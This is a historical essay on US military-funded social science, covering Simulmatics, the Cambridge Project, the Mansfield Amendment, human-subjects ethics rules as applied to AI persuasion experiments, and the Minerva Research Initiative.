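Project Camelot's planners hoped to forecast revolutions from social data, and the scholars they cited included Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. By then Pool had spent several years on a similar project with American voters. He led much of the research at the Simulmatics Corporation, which Edward Greenfield, an advertising man, had founded in 1959. The company sorted voters into types and calculated how each type would respond to a campaign theme. It later took Pentagon contracts in Vietnam, and Pool went on to help plan the Cambridge Project, a Pentagon-funded computing program that Harvard and MIT students opposed in 1969. That year Congress also limited the research the Pentagon could fund.

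### The People Machine

For its first product, Simulmatics pooled old Gallup and Roper polls instead of doing its own interviews. The polls covered about 130,000 interviews, according to Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018), and the team put them on punch cards for an IBM 704 computer. It divided the respondents into 480 types by traits such as region, religion, income and sex. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, give the example "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". For each type, the team recorded its members' poll answers on subjects such as McCarthyism and the hydrogen bomb. Preparing the cards took a very long time, but after that the team could get an answer from the machine in about 40 minutes, according to the technology site Digital Trends.

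A campaign could then ask what would happen if its candidate took a stronger position on civil rights, or talked more about his religion. The computer looked up how each type of voter felt about the subject, applied a rule for how those feelings would change votes, and added up the results.

If the 130,000 interviews were split evenly, each type would have about 270 people, enough for a rough estimate of opinion. But the types differed in size and each poll included only some of the questions, so many estimates rested on far fewer people. Simmons and Hare call this the "sparse cell problem", and pollsters still struggle with it. Pooling the polls also required assuming that opinions from several years earlier still held.

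The people behind the cards had agreed to answer a pollster's questions. Nobody asked them whether a political campaign could reuse the answers.

### Kennedy's religion

In 1960 John F. Kennedy's campaign wanted to know whether his Catholicism would lose him the election. In August, Simulmatics responded by simulating an election in which religion was the main issue. The team based the simulation's rules on research about voters under "cross-pressure", whose party and religion pull them in opposite directions. One source was *Voting*, a 1954 book by Bernard Berelson, Paul Lazarsfeld and William McPhee. McPhee also worked on the simulation.

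The rules treated Protestant Republicans as likely to vote much as they had in 1956, but shifted Protestant Democrats who had told pollsters they objected to a Catholic president to Kennedy's opponent, Richard Nixon. They also shifted some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy. The team then weighted the types by their share of each state's population.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two states each have 1,000 voters, of whom 550 are Democrats, so a forecast based on party alone would treat them as identical. The first has 400 Protestant Democrats, 150 Catholic Democrats and 50 Catholic Republicans. If a fifth of the Protestant Democrats switch to Nixon and two-fifths of the Catholic Republicans switch to Kennedy, Kennedy loses 80 votes, gains 20 and ends with 490, or 49 percent. The second state has 200 Protestant Democrats, 350 Catholic Democrats and 150 Catholic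 Republicans. At the same rates, Kennedy loses 40 votes, gains 60 and ends with 570, or 57 percent.

The company concluded that Kennedy had already lost most of the Protestant votes he would lose over his religion. "The net worst has been done," it told the campaign, in a passage quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018). Speaking openly about religion would therefore lose him few additional votes, and might win over Catholics and others who resented prejudice. In September Kennedy defended his faith before a group of Protestant ministers in Houston. He may have done so without help from a computer, since political advisers could reach the same conclusion on their own.

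Holme and Liljeros (2015), in *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science*, write that Pool's team predicted the election's outcome "with 82% accuracy". That figure is almost certainly a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated and actual Kennedy vote across 32 Northern states, which means the simulation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between states (0.82² ≈ 0.67). A correlation does not measure how close each prediction was, and it would have been the same if the simulation had given Kennedy ten points too many in every state. *Election Simulation* (1965), a review of the project in a sociology journal, therefore also looked at the size of the errors. It pointed out that the rule for Protestant Republicans already favored Nixon because it started from 1956, when Dwight Eisenhower won by a landslide.

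This was a respectable result for a model built mainly on polls from the 1950s, and it suggests that the rules about religion were roughly right. It is not evidence for the advice, which concerned what would happen if Kennedy talked about religion more. He ran only one campaign, and unlike Carl Hovland's Army film experiments, it had no control group.

Kennedy won the popular vote by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so almost anything his campaign did could have made the difference, and Simulmatics claimed credit. In January 1961 *Harper's* magazine described the company's "People-Machine" as Kennedy's secret weapon and quoted the political scientist Harold Lasswell calling it "the A-bomb of the social sciences". The public reaction was almost universal condemnation, according to Spicer's *The People Machine* (2020). In 1964 Eugene Burdick published *The 480*, a novel in which a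 group of Republicans hires a similar company to choose a president.

Simulmatics's critics and salesmen agreed that its machine was powerful, but neither group had tested that claim. Simmons and Hare think it is obvious in hindsight that the computers of the time were far too weak to simulate voters well. They are interested in a successor method, in which researchers ask a language model to answer survey questions as a member of some group would. Unlike the punch cards, a language model can answer questions that no pollster has asked, but someone still has to check its answers against those of real people.

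### From shampoo to Saigon

After the election, Simulmatics offered its methods to nearly anyone who would pay. It helped *The New York Times* report early results of the 1962 midterm elections, but the newspaper canceled the contract. It also planned how to sell shampoo and dog food and tried to predict when and where riots would break out in American cities, according to *Before Google and Facebook*, Business Standard's review of Jill Lepore's *If Then* (2020), the main history of the company.

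The Pentagon became Simulmatics' most dependable customer, and in most years the company earned income from contracts with the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's office for new technology. According to Spicer, the work was meant to help governments in Latin America and Vietnam defeat insurgents and to keep newly independent countries from siding with the Soviet Union. In one kind of project, researchers searched a country's newspapers and broadcasts for words that might signal a coming revolution. This was close to what Camelot had promised, but it was smaller and did not attract the same publicity.

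During the Vietnam War, Simulmatics, a private firm with professors on its payroll, ran an office in Saigon and sent interviewers to question villagers and soldiers. Its persuasion research for psychological operations included a 1967 report that considered how to improve Chieu Hoi, a program that used leaflets, broadcasts and promised benefits to encourage Viet Cong fighters to defect.

Lepore judges the company's work harshly, and *Business Standard*'s reviewer took from her book that Pool lacked the basic competence expected of a scientist. That review is a hostile, secondhand summary of one scholar's character and weak evidence about any particular study. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating people with language models, makes a more telling criticism. It argues that Simulmatics promised to model everything from the purchase of a dishwasher to the defeat of an insurgency, a range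 so wide that hardly anyone could ground or test its predictions. An election forecast can be checked against the vote count in each state, but a forecast of unrest in a Vietnamese province has no such result to check against, especially when the army that paid for the forecast is also operating there.

Students protested against the company and against Pool personally. The company closed in 1971. Spicer thinks its conclusions were "probably not that useful in changing behavior" and that it was in many ways a shell that hid professors' military research from public view. The professors' students and colleagues often did not know who was paying, but the professors did, so the firm was not a funding front like the Human Ecology Fund.

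### The Cambridge Project

In late 1968, MIT was renting an IBM 7094 whose main users had moved to a newer machine, and the rent would become a burden without another grant. Pool and J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had run ARPA's computing office, proposed using the computer for a large social science program. According to The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, the idea suited ARPA's behavioral science staff, who needed a big project to restore their standing within the Pentagon.

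The Cambridge Project was to last five years and link computers at MIT and Harvard, so that scholars could store behavioral data and analyze it with shared programs. The proposal listed 24 kinds of data as examples, including foreign opinion polls, studies of peasant attitudes and material on youth movements.

Student opponents read the list as a description of the Pentagon's enemies. They pointed to a 1966 advisory panel that had told the Defense Department it was responsible for "pacification and the battle of ideas" and would need the behavioral sciences for both. In their view, a system that made it easy to compare peasants' attitudes across countries would help the Army decide which villages to win over or attack. They thought it would also help governments watch protesters, such as the students. On September 26, 1969, about 175 demonstrators marched peacefully into the office of Harvard's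 dean, Franklin Ford (Hollander and Magalif, 1969, *175 March Into Univ. Hall, Protest Project Cambridge*).

The organizers replied that they were building methods. They said the programs would be unclassified and open to any scholar, and that researchers would choose their own subjects and control their own data. They said the list of data only illustrated what the programs could handle.

Later reporting partly supports the organizers' account of what they were building. In 1970 The Harvard Crimson described the project as an attempt to develop a common computer language, which is very different from a file on the world's peasants. Even without a Pentagon data bank, the students had a reasonable worry about who would benefit, because a general tool for analyzing opinion data is most useful to whoever has the most data and computers. In 1969 that was usually the government.

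A faculty subcommittee under the physicist Harvey Brooks voted 5 to 3 for Harvard to join the Cambridge Project as an institution. Magalif (1969) reported in *Faculty Had to Fight to Discuss Defense-Tied Cambridge Project* that only the protests of a few professors kept the university from joining before the full faculty had discussed it. Harvard then stayed out but left individuals free to take part. Forty-two of its social and behavioral scientists received a total of $434,728 from the project, an average of about $10,000 each.

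By December 1971 the controversy had faded. *Social Science for Social Control?* (Lennihan, 1971) reported that the project was still receiving $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department, and that most people who remembered it had no idea it still existed.

### What the Mansfield Amendment required

Congress had its own doubts about military social science. At hearings in May 1968, Senator William Fulbright accused the Pentagon's civilian leaders of "assuming the responsibility for making political judgments all over the world". Prominent scholars were also turning against the work. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, called Pentagon-funded social science "the ideological defense of a partisan position".

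Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Senate majority leader, was mainly concerned with the military's broader role in funding science. He thought the armed forces paid for too much of the country's basic science and that civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation should take over. His amendment became section 203 of the military authorization act for fiscal 1970, which passed in November 1969. It barred the Pentagon from using money authorized by that act for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

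Congress softened the rule in the following year's act to require only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", as judged by the secretary of defense. Almost any study of human behavior could meet that standard, so the new wording left the decision to the department that wanted the research.

Even the strict version of the amendment, read literally, did not exclude research like Camelot, the kind critics minded most. The Army could easily have justified a study of how to prevent insurgencies, because it had a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. The Navy's open grants for basic psychology, which critics minded least, would have been much harder to justify.

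The Mansfield Amendment remained influential after its wording was softened. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of ARPA's computing office, links the amendment to pressure for applied research at the agency during the 1970s, when universities received a smaller share of its budget. The softer rule was already in force when Philip Zimbardo ran his mock prison in 1971, yet the Navy's magazine still claimed a military use for the results.

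### How far the money fell

The Defense Department's budget for social research related to foreign affairs fell to $3.3 million in 1969 and to almost nothing in later years, according to Rohde's essay for the Stimson Center. The 1969 figure is 88 percent below the $27 million the department had for foreign-area research in fiscal 1968. The two figures may not cover exactly the same research, since agencies defined "foreign area" and "social" research differently.

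The Mansfield Amendment cannot have caused most of that drop, because it passed at the end of 1969 and applied to the next year's money. Rohde attributes the drop to direct cuts by Congress and does not mention the amendment when discussing it. The amendment may help explain why the budget did not recover. After Camelot, Congress had cut social science money only briefly, and Rohde notes that budgets began rising again as the Vietnam War intensified.

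The $3.3 million also leaves out the Cambridge Project's $1.5 million a year, which came from the same department but paid for developing computer methods, not research on foreign affairs. Nor does it include the psychology research that the Office of Naval Research continued to fund. Researchers who could describe their work as computing, training or human performance were in a much better position than those who studied Latin American politics.

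### From campuses to contractors

Rohde argues that the Camelot affair exposed a split between academic researchers and those who worked on military contracts. The split widened in the late 1960s and led to a group of for-profit companies that did foreign affairs research "detached from and unresponsive to academic social science". In 1969, American University ended its connection with the office that had planned Camelot, whose staff and work passed to the American Institutes for Research, a private nonprofit.

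Protest gave the Army a strong reason to move such work off campus. The amendment gave it no particular reason to do so, since a university could study counterinsurgency as legally as a company could. The Cambridge Project needed a university's consent, which meant committees, a faculty debate and students who could obtain the proposal and print parts of it, while a private contractor near Washington needed only a contract. The contractor's reports went to the sponsor, and its employees had no tenure to protect them if they objected. Scholars elsewhere seldom saw the work, so they could not correct it.

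Some of this movement had begun well before 1969, with RAND, Simulmatics and the Pentagon's turn to subcontractors after Camelot, and the protests and budget cuts sped it up.

It is harder to establish how much of the research survived the move. Open university research on foreign societies under military contracts clearly shrank, because its budget nearly disappeared and no civilian agency replaced it on the same scale. Applied work on insurgency and propaganda continued in private organizations, but Rohde's 2007 account doesn't quantify it, and the totals she reports would exclude studies that contractors did under other budget headings. Because the war was unpopular, many academics would have stopped studying counterinsurgency around 1970 even if the Pentagon had kept paying, so the topic's decline in universities is not clear evidence that money had steered them toward it.

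The restrictions probably reduced the research that outsiders could read and moved an unknown share of the rest out of public view. A historian could narrow the uncertainty by tracing whether each project on the Pentagon's 1968 list of social science projects ended, found a civilian sponsor, or reappeared a few years later under a contractor's name.

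## Ethics review boards and what they do not review

American ethics review boards grew mainly out of medical scandals, above all the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US Public Health Service ordered the institutions it funded to review their research on people seven months after Project Camelot was cancelled in July 1965, but the two events had little to do with each other. Camelot led instead to the State Department's clearance council. The boards' medical origin helps to explain why they look closely at what happens to the people in a study and hardly at all at what a sponsor does with the results.

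### Medical scandals and the first rules

In 1963 doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 patients without telling them what the injections contained. The Public Health Service had helped fund the research. In February 1966 Surgeon General William Stewart, who headed the Service, announced that any institution seeking a Service grant must first have a committee review the proposed research on people. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how the researchers would obtain informed consent, and the risks and likely medical benefits.

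This policy covered research that the service paid others to do, but not the service's own studies. Since 1932 its doctors had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. They let the men believe they were receiving care and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study continued for six years after the 1966 policy, until an Associated Press report in July 1972 made it a national scandal.

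Senator Edward Kennedy, who later questioned the CIA about MKULTRA, held hearings on human experiments in 1973, and Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974. The act required institutions that applied for Public Health Service money to have review boards for biomedical and behavioral research, and it created a national commission to work out ethical principles. The CIA's experiments became public only the following year, so they can't have prompted the law. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) quotes an account from the *AMA Journal of Ethics* that traces the federal rules to Tuskegee and to Willowbrook, a New York institution where researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children with mental disabilities.

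### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

The commission's Belmont Report, dated April 18, 1979, set out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing likely benefits, and minimizing risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers don't keep choosing poor or captive people because they are easy to recruit. The commission wrote that, in practice, these principles call for informed consent, a careful weighing of risks and benefits, and fair selection of subjects.

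The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other agencies adopted the Common Rule on June 18, 1991. It built on regulations that HHS's predecessor first published in 1974. Other agencies joined later, including AmeriCorps, the national service agency, in 2024. AmeriCorps' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024) lists the Defense Department and the CIA as examples of agencies the rule can cover.

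The agencies published a major revision of the Common Rule in 2017, and institutions had to comply with most of it from January 21, 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Consent forms must now generally open with the information that would matter most to someone deciding whether to take part. Agency heads still decide whether the rule covers a particular activity, but HHS says their decisions must now be consistent with the Belmont principles.

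Before approving a study, a board checks that the researchers have kept risks low, chosen subjects fairly, and planned to obtain consent and protect people's privacy. It can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.

### The Pentagon's stricter consent law

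Congress gave review boards less power to waive informed consent in military research. Under 10 U.S.C. 980, the Defense Department may not fund research on a person as an "experimental subject" without that person's advance informed consent. If the research is meant to benefit the subject, a legal representative can consent instead. The secretary of defense can waive the requirement only for certain research on medical products that the armed forces need, so a review board can't waive it for a persuasion experiment.

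The department reads "experimental subject" to mean someone to whom researchers do something to measure its effect. The people who received Project Revere's unannounced leaflet drops fit that description well, and the Air Force could hardly have paid for the drops under this law. The people Camelot planned to survey would probably not have counted, because the surveys would have asked about their opinions without trying to change them.

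The department's instruction on human research also requires consent forms to state that the department is funding the study. The Common Rule's list of what researchers must tell subjects includes the purpose, procedures, risks and benefits of the research, but not the sponsor. However, the 2017 revision also requires researchers to provide the information a reasonable person would want, and a board could decide that this includes who is paying.

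### Schrag's objection

The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials extended medical rules to the social sciences with little evidence that social scientists were harming anyone. He traces the extension partly to a mid-1960s House inquiry into federal personality tests that asked intimate questions. The hearings before the 1974 act dealt mainly with medicine and with efforts to control behavior, such as psychosurgery. The national commission's eleven members included two psychologists but no sociologist, anthropologist or political scientist.

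Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had led much of Simulmatics' research, campaigned against the draft rules that followed the Belmont Report. In 1980 he called them a "new censorship" of social research. The final rules of 1981 exempted most surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior. Schrag argues that universities and federal officials later undermined the exemptions by having boards or their staff decide which projects qualified.

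Defenders of review can point to cases such as Philip Zimbardo's mock prison and Laud Humphreys's study of men who had sex in public toilets. In the late 1960s Humphreys, a sociologist, watched the men, noted their license plates, and later interviewed some of them at home under the pretense of a health survey. The men could have lost their jobs or marriages if exposed. Defenders also argue that deceiving people or studying them without permission wrongs them even if it does not injure them, so counting injuries misses part of the reason for review.

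Schrag's argument is strongest for interviews, which resemble journalism more than medicine and in which people can usually tell they are being questioned. It is weaker for experiments that try to change how people think or behave, as AI persuasion studies do. Even for those experiments, a board is a limited safeguard, since Stanford's human subjects committee approved the prison experiment. Better evidence about what boards achieve would help both sides. In *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025), Molly Klote, a recent director of the federal office that oversees research on people, says nobody had collected data on whether some of the revised rule's main requirements work.

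### Harm from applying the results

Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule requires a board to check that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. When weighing risks, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as the research's effects on public policy.

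An ethics review board can treat the value of learning which arguments change minds as a reason to approve an experiment, but it should not treat the chance that someone will use those arguments to mislead voters as a reason to refuse.

The exclusion has a good justification. A university board might have only five members, and nobody elected them to decide which facts the public should have. Without the exclusion, members could block research that might support a policy they disliked, or stop useful dual-use research, such as a study of flood warnings. Schrag and Pool worried about censorship even with the exclusion in place.

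No one else is responsible for reviewing the long-term effects of research that ethics boards leave out. The Belmont Report says "members of the larger society" should recognize the longer-term risks and benefits of new knowledge, but it doesn't assign that task to any committee. A university can set up a separate body to consider misuse, but the Common Rule doesn't require one.

Under this rule, a modern board would have had few grounds for refusing Camelot if its interviewers had asked permission, kept answers confidential and avoided distressing questions. Johan Galtung objected that the design served governments against rebels, but his objection concerns how the Army would apply the findings, which a board should set aside.

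### Harmless behavioral interventions

Many persuasion experiments do not need a board's approval. Since the 2017 revision, the Common Rule has exempted research on "benign behavioral interventions", meaning brief, harmless and painless procedures that researchers have no reason to think subjects will find offensive or embarrassing. Examples in the rule include playing an online game and deciding how to divide a small amount of cash with someone else, according to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*.

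HHS (2017) published a federal advisory committee's guide to the conditions. Subjects must be adults who agree in advance to take part. The intervention should last a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, although researchers can collect data for longer. They can collect data only through spoken or written answers, subjects' own data entry, or observation and recording. They must also protect privacy, for example by not recording who the subjects are. If they do record identities and the answers could harm someone, a board carries out a "limited review" of the privacy safeguards. Klote doubted that limited review works, but had no data to prove it.

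The exemption allows deception only if subjects agree to it beforehand. Researchers don't have to reveal the trick, but they must warn people that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purpose. In one of the committee's examples, which is exempt, restaurant customers agree to a study knowing that the researchers will explain parts of it only afterward, and then receive bills with or without a suggested tip. In another, students agree to take part after a similar warning, and a simulated dating app then rejects them. This study isn't exempt because many students would probably feel humiliated.

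### Research outside the rule

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Support generally means funding or other material help, according to terms proposed by the Office for Human Research Protections at HHS. Separate federal rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that pays for its own test of a chatbot's persuasiveness is therefore mostly outside these rules, as Facebook was when it altered users' news feeds to study their emotions.

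In 2015 the agencies proposed extending the rule to some clinical trials without federal funding, but they dropped this from the final version. The extension would have covered little research on political persuasion, because the rule counts only studies of health-related outcomes as clinical trials. State law fills some gaps. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to research on people in the state regardless of who pays for it.

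A company can also give records from a finished experiment to a university professor. If the professor can't readily identify the people in them, analyzing the records doesn't count as research on human subjects under the rule. The university's board may then have nothing to review, even if the company never told its users about the experiment.

Since the 2017 revision, the rule's definition of research has also excluded authorized operations that support intelligence, defense and other national security missions. Each agency decides which of its activities qualify. If a psychological operations unit tested two versions of a message on a foreign audience and kept the one that worked better, its department could treat the test as part of an operation, even though a university would call the same test an experiment.

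### A chatbot test, step by step

Suppose a university team with a National Science Foundation grant recruits 1,000 American adults from an online survey panel. The researchers tell participants they will spend ten minutes talking with an AI chatbot that may try to change their minds. With half of them, the chatbot argues for a proposed sales tax to pay for buses, and with the rest it chats about cooking. Everyone then reports whether they would vote for the tax, and the team doesn't record names.

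The study is research on human subjects, and the federal grant brings it under the Common Rule. It probably qualifies for the exemption because the participants are adults who have agreed to take part, the conversation is short, the subject is unlikely to upset anyone, and the answers are anonymous. At many universities a staff member would confirm this without sending the study to the full board.

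Small changes in the design lead to different answers.

| Version of the test | Does the Common Rule apply? | Is the test exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know they are talking with an AI system | Yes | Probably |
| Participants think the chatbot is a person, after agreeing to be misled | Yes | Probably |
| Participants think the chatbot is a person, with no warning | Yes | No |
| The chatbot argues with participants every evening for a week | Yes | No |
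| A company tests the chatbot on its own users, without federal money | Usually not | Not applicable |

If the study does go to a board, the members can ask many questions about how it treats participants. They can ask whether the chatbot might invent facts, become abusive, or push someone to disclose private matters, and whether the researchers will correct false claims afterward. They can also ask how the team will store the conversations and whether participants can leave without losing their payment. If the team wants to hide that the partner is a machine, members can ask why the experiment wouldn't work otherwise.

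Suppose 54 percent of the people who heard the argument support the tax, compared with 50 percent of the control group. The effect is 4 percentage points, or about 20 of the 500 people who heard it. The board can consider whether influencing their votes harmed those 20 people. If a campaign then used the same chatbot on 2 million voters and the effect held, the tax would gain 80,000 supporters. The board should not count that as a risk of the study, even if the team publishes the chatbot's instructions and a foreign government copies them.

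The board has more difficulty considering who will use the chatbot. It can ask about the sponsor if the answer affects the participants, for instance because the sponsor will receive their conversations. But disliking the sponsor's plans for the findings is not a proper reason to refuse the study. Bystanders, such as voters outside the study, also get little protection because the board's test concerns risks to subjects.

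### Oversight since 2025

OHRP oversees research on people that HHS conducts or funds. It seldom punishes anyone, but after a 2021 report that a participant in a depression study had died by suicide, it found wider problems with ethics review at the New York State Psychiatric Institute and halted all HHS-funded clinical research there. Lisa Buchanan, then the head of compliance, said the investigation took up perhaps 60 to 70 percent of her division's time, according to a story carried by the Center for Genetics and Society.

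The office now has much less capacity. Klote, a retired Army colonel, was due to start as director in October 2024. HHS dismissed her effective July 18, 2025, after she had fought the decision for months. Her deputy and other senior staff also left. By mid-2026 only 10 employees remained, according to PureSource News. Advisers had recommended at least 42 when the office opened in 2000. An HHS spokeswoman said the office "remains fully engaged and capable".

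Klote told Defino that she wanted to deregulate and streamline, and she had planned to test some requirements experimentally before changing them. She had also begun meeting with other agencies about new Common Rule provisions for classified research on people. Nobody else at OHRP had a security clearance, and the two colleagues she requested clearances for have since left.

In March 2026 OHRP changed the assurance, the written promise to follow federal rules that an institution must make before it does HHS-funded research on people. Institutions held 12,533 active assurances in February 2025. Previously, an American university could check a box to extend its promise to all its research on people, whoever paid for it, and OHRP could then investigate studies that had no federal money. The new form has no such box. Universities can still apply the Common Rule to all their research on people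 as their own policy, but OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form* explains that the office will no longer oversee research covered only by that policy.

Many universities had stopped checking the box years earlier, so the change may affect fewer studies than it seems to. It does matter for university research on AI persuasion funded by companies or foundations. If a university's board mishandles such a study, participants can complain to the university and may have rights under some states' laws, but OHRP no longer has authority to step in.

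HHS is also considering another revision of the Common Rule that would widen exemptions for some low-risk research and make minor changes to studies easier to approve, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. Gill fears that the revision will weaken consent, partly because HHS wants to clarify what counts as "undue influence" on vulnerable people. HHS had not published a proposed text as of late September 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the revision will do so. Some of the pressure for simpler rules comes from scientists. A 2025 National Academies report offered 53 options for easing research regulation, including the rules on human subjects, according to *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies.

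Wider exemptions would change little for the ten-minute chatbot test, which probably doesn't need a board's approval now. They would matter more for the week-long and undisclosed-deception versions, if HHS decided those were low-risk too.

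## The Pentagon's social science after 2001 and its turn to AI influence tools

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon again wanted help from social scientists, mainly for its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Its main university program, the Minerva Research Initiative, applied several lessons of the Cold War scandals: the work was unclassified, publications named the sponsor, and research on people needed approval. The Army's battlefield program had weaker protections, and leaders of the American Psychological Association shaped its ethics policy to suit the military. The Pentagon closed Minerva in March 2025. That August, a journalist reported that U.S. Special Operations Command wanted AI software to run influence campaigns abroad.

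### Social scientists with combat units

In 2007 the Army began placing anthropologists and other social scientists with combat brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq through the Human Terrain System. They interviewed local people and advised commanders on their grievances, leaders and customs. Supporters hoped officers who understood a district would use less force there, which had also been the main argument for Project Camelot.

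The executive board of the American Anthropological Association publicly opposed the program that October. The board doubted that people in a war zone could freely consent to an interview when the interviewer arrived with soldiers. It worried that commanders might use the answers to choose targets. It also feared that people in other countries would suspect every anthropologist of working for the US military. Survey researchers in Chile had met similar distrust after Camelot.

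The association reacted much faster than it had to Camelot, when members took more than a year to endorse a cautious statement, but it still could not stop anyone from joining the Human Terrain System. According to an NPR story carried by WGBH, the program "ended in disaster" after several of its researchers died in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army closed it in 2014.

### The psychologists' ethics policy

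In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) decided that psychologists could ethically take part in national security interrogations. Ten years later David Hoffman, a lawyer the association had hired to investigate, reported that senior APA officials, including the ethics director, had secretly colluded with the Defense Department (DOD) on the policy. He found that they had kept the rules loose enough for psychologists to work in the department's harsh interrogation program. According to Rohde's essay for the Stimson Center, Hoffman concluded that the officials had acted as if "what was best for DOD was best for APA".

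The officials wanted to "curry favor" with agencies that employed many psychologists and supported military psychology, because they thought this would help the discipline grow. They were not seeking Pentagon grants for the association. The APA had honored the Office of Naval Research in the 1950s for similar support, but it did so openly, and no ethics rule was at stake. Requiring scholars to name their funders would not have exposed the collusion, because nobody had paid for the policy.

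In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. Several people Hoffman named dispute the findings, and some sued for defamation. Rohde calls the case extreme and does not equate Minerva with torture, but thinks it shows what can happen when a profession confuses its own interests with those of security agencies.

### How Minerva chose and checked its research

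Defense Secretary Robert Gates started the Minerva Research Initiative in 2008. According to Evans, in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again*, Gates thought the government had made too many mistakes because it had not tried to understand the countries it was dealing with. By 2020 the program cost about $15 million a year, less than 40 percent of what the Pentagon spent on social science other than psychology in 1967, even before adjusting for inflation.

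The Department of Defense's last call for proposals, with deadlines in late 2024 and early 2025, describes how a project got its money.

1. Officials in the defense secretary's office chose the topics. The last call had six, including social cohesion, the Arctic, deterrence and the measurement of influence.
2. Scholars sent a four-page outline. Everything they submitted had to be unclassified. A steering committee expected to invite up to 40 of them to send full proposals.
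3. Reviewers, who could include university faculty, assessed the full proposals after declaring that they had no known conflicts of interest. Government staff made the final choice.
4. Before starting any research on people, the winners needed approval from a Defense Department official as well as clearance from their own university.
5. Every publication had to name Minerva as the sponsor. Researchers also had to give the department a copy before release so that it could check for sensitive information.

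Several of these steps would have prevented problems in the earlier cases. Hugo Nutini could not have hidden the Army's role from Chilean scholars if the design he gave them had carried the required acknowledgment. The fourth step was stricter than the Common Rule because it covered even studies that the rule exempts, so a ten-minute chatbot test that a university could clear in an afternoon would also have needed the Pentagon's approval.

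The fifth step qualifies "open publication." The call doesn't specify what would happen if an official objected to a passage, or how long the check could take. The check is still far less restrictive than the Pentagon's response to Camelot, when it classified documents that would have shown how individual studies fitted into a larger plan.

The safeguards also left the choice of questions largely with the sponsor. Reviewers gave equal weight to scientific merit and to relevance to the department's interests, and the department especially wanted research that supported its 2022 National Defense Strategy. Scholars and their sponsor still adjusted to each other, as they had in the past, but anyone could now read the sponsor's side of that process online.

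The topic on influence returned to questions that the Air Force had asked in Project Revere. Department officials wrote that there was no agreed definition of influence and that many studies relied on figures from social media platforms. These figures often correlated with changes in attitude but seldom established causation. The officials wanted measures that could track influence in groups as well as individuals, and across real events as well as the media. They would not accept projects that looked only at media. Better measures would help a government see whether a hostile campaign was working and help it run its own.

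### What the safeguards left open

Rohde accepts that Minerva dealt with the ethics of individual projects. Its managers promised academic freedom and protected the people under study. But Rohde objects to the program's broader purpose, which was to serve American security goals whose effects abroad many people contest, and good administration could not change that purpose.

Johan Galtung's test, whether a project's design takes one side, gives different results for different Minerva topics. One topic was how Pacific island communities might cope with rising seas, and islanders could use the findings as well as the Pentagon could. Another was which actions by the United States and its allies would deter China or Russia, so its design took a side. A scholar might reasonably accept either grant, but would need a different justification for each.

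The anthropologist David Price, who has written a history of his field's ties to the CIA, doubted that Minerva could do what it was created for. He told NPR that people under occupation know they are occupied, and that cultural knowledge can't persuade them that the occupation is in their interest. Over time Minerva moved away from its original purpose toward subjects such as Russian disinformation and how to strengthen alliances.

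### The 2020 evaluation and the first attempt to close Minerva

In a 2020 evaluation, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, found that the research was of high quality and judged that the program "has made important contributions". They also wanted the department to get the results to people who could use them.

In February of that year the Pentagon announced that it was ending Minerva anyway. The decision was part of a search for savings under Defense Secretary Mark Esper that produced over $5 billion in cuts, according to COSSA's *Administration Plans to Eliminate DOD Social Science Research Program*. The department said it wanted to focus on modernization, which Price summed up as "Less money for humans, more money for robots". In *Pentagon Proposes Cuts to Social Science Research*, Redden (2020) found scholars divided. Supporters valued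 the research and the contacts it created between social scientists and the military, while critics worried about how Pentagon money had shaped some areas of social science.

Minerva survived, and its later rounds were larger. The table uses the Department of Defense's *DOD Awards $20.8M in Grants for Projects to Support Research* (2021), its 2023 announcement and, for the final round, its 2025 list of canceled awards.

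| Round | Total | Teams | Average per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced January 2021 | $20.8 million | 15 | $1.4 million |
| Announced May 2023 | $18 million | 11 | $1.6 million |
| 2024 | $46.8 million | 19 | $2.5 million |

The 2024 total leaves out a Princeton award of about $1 million, a joint project with Britain and some small partnerships with military colleges.

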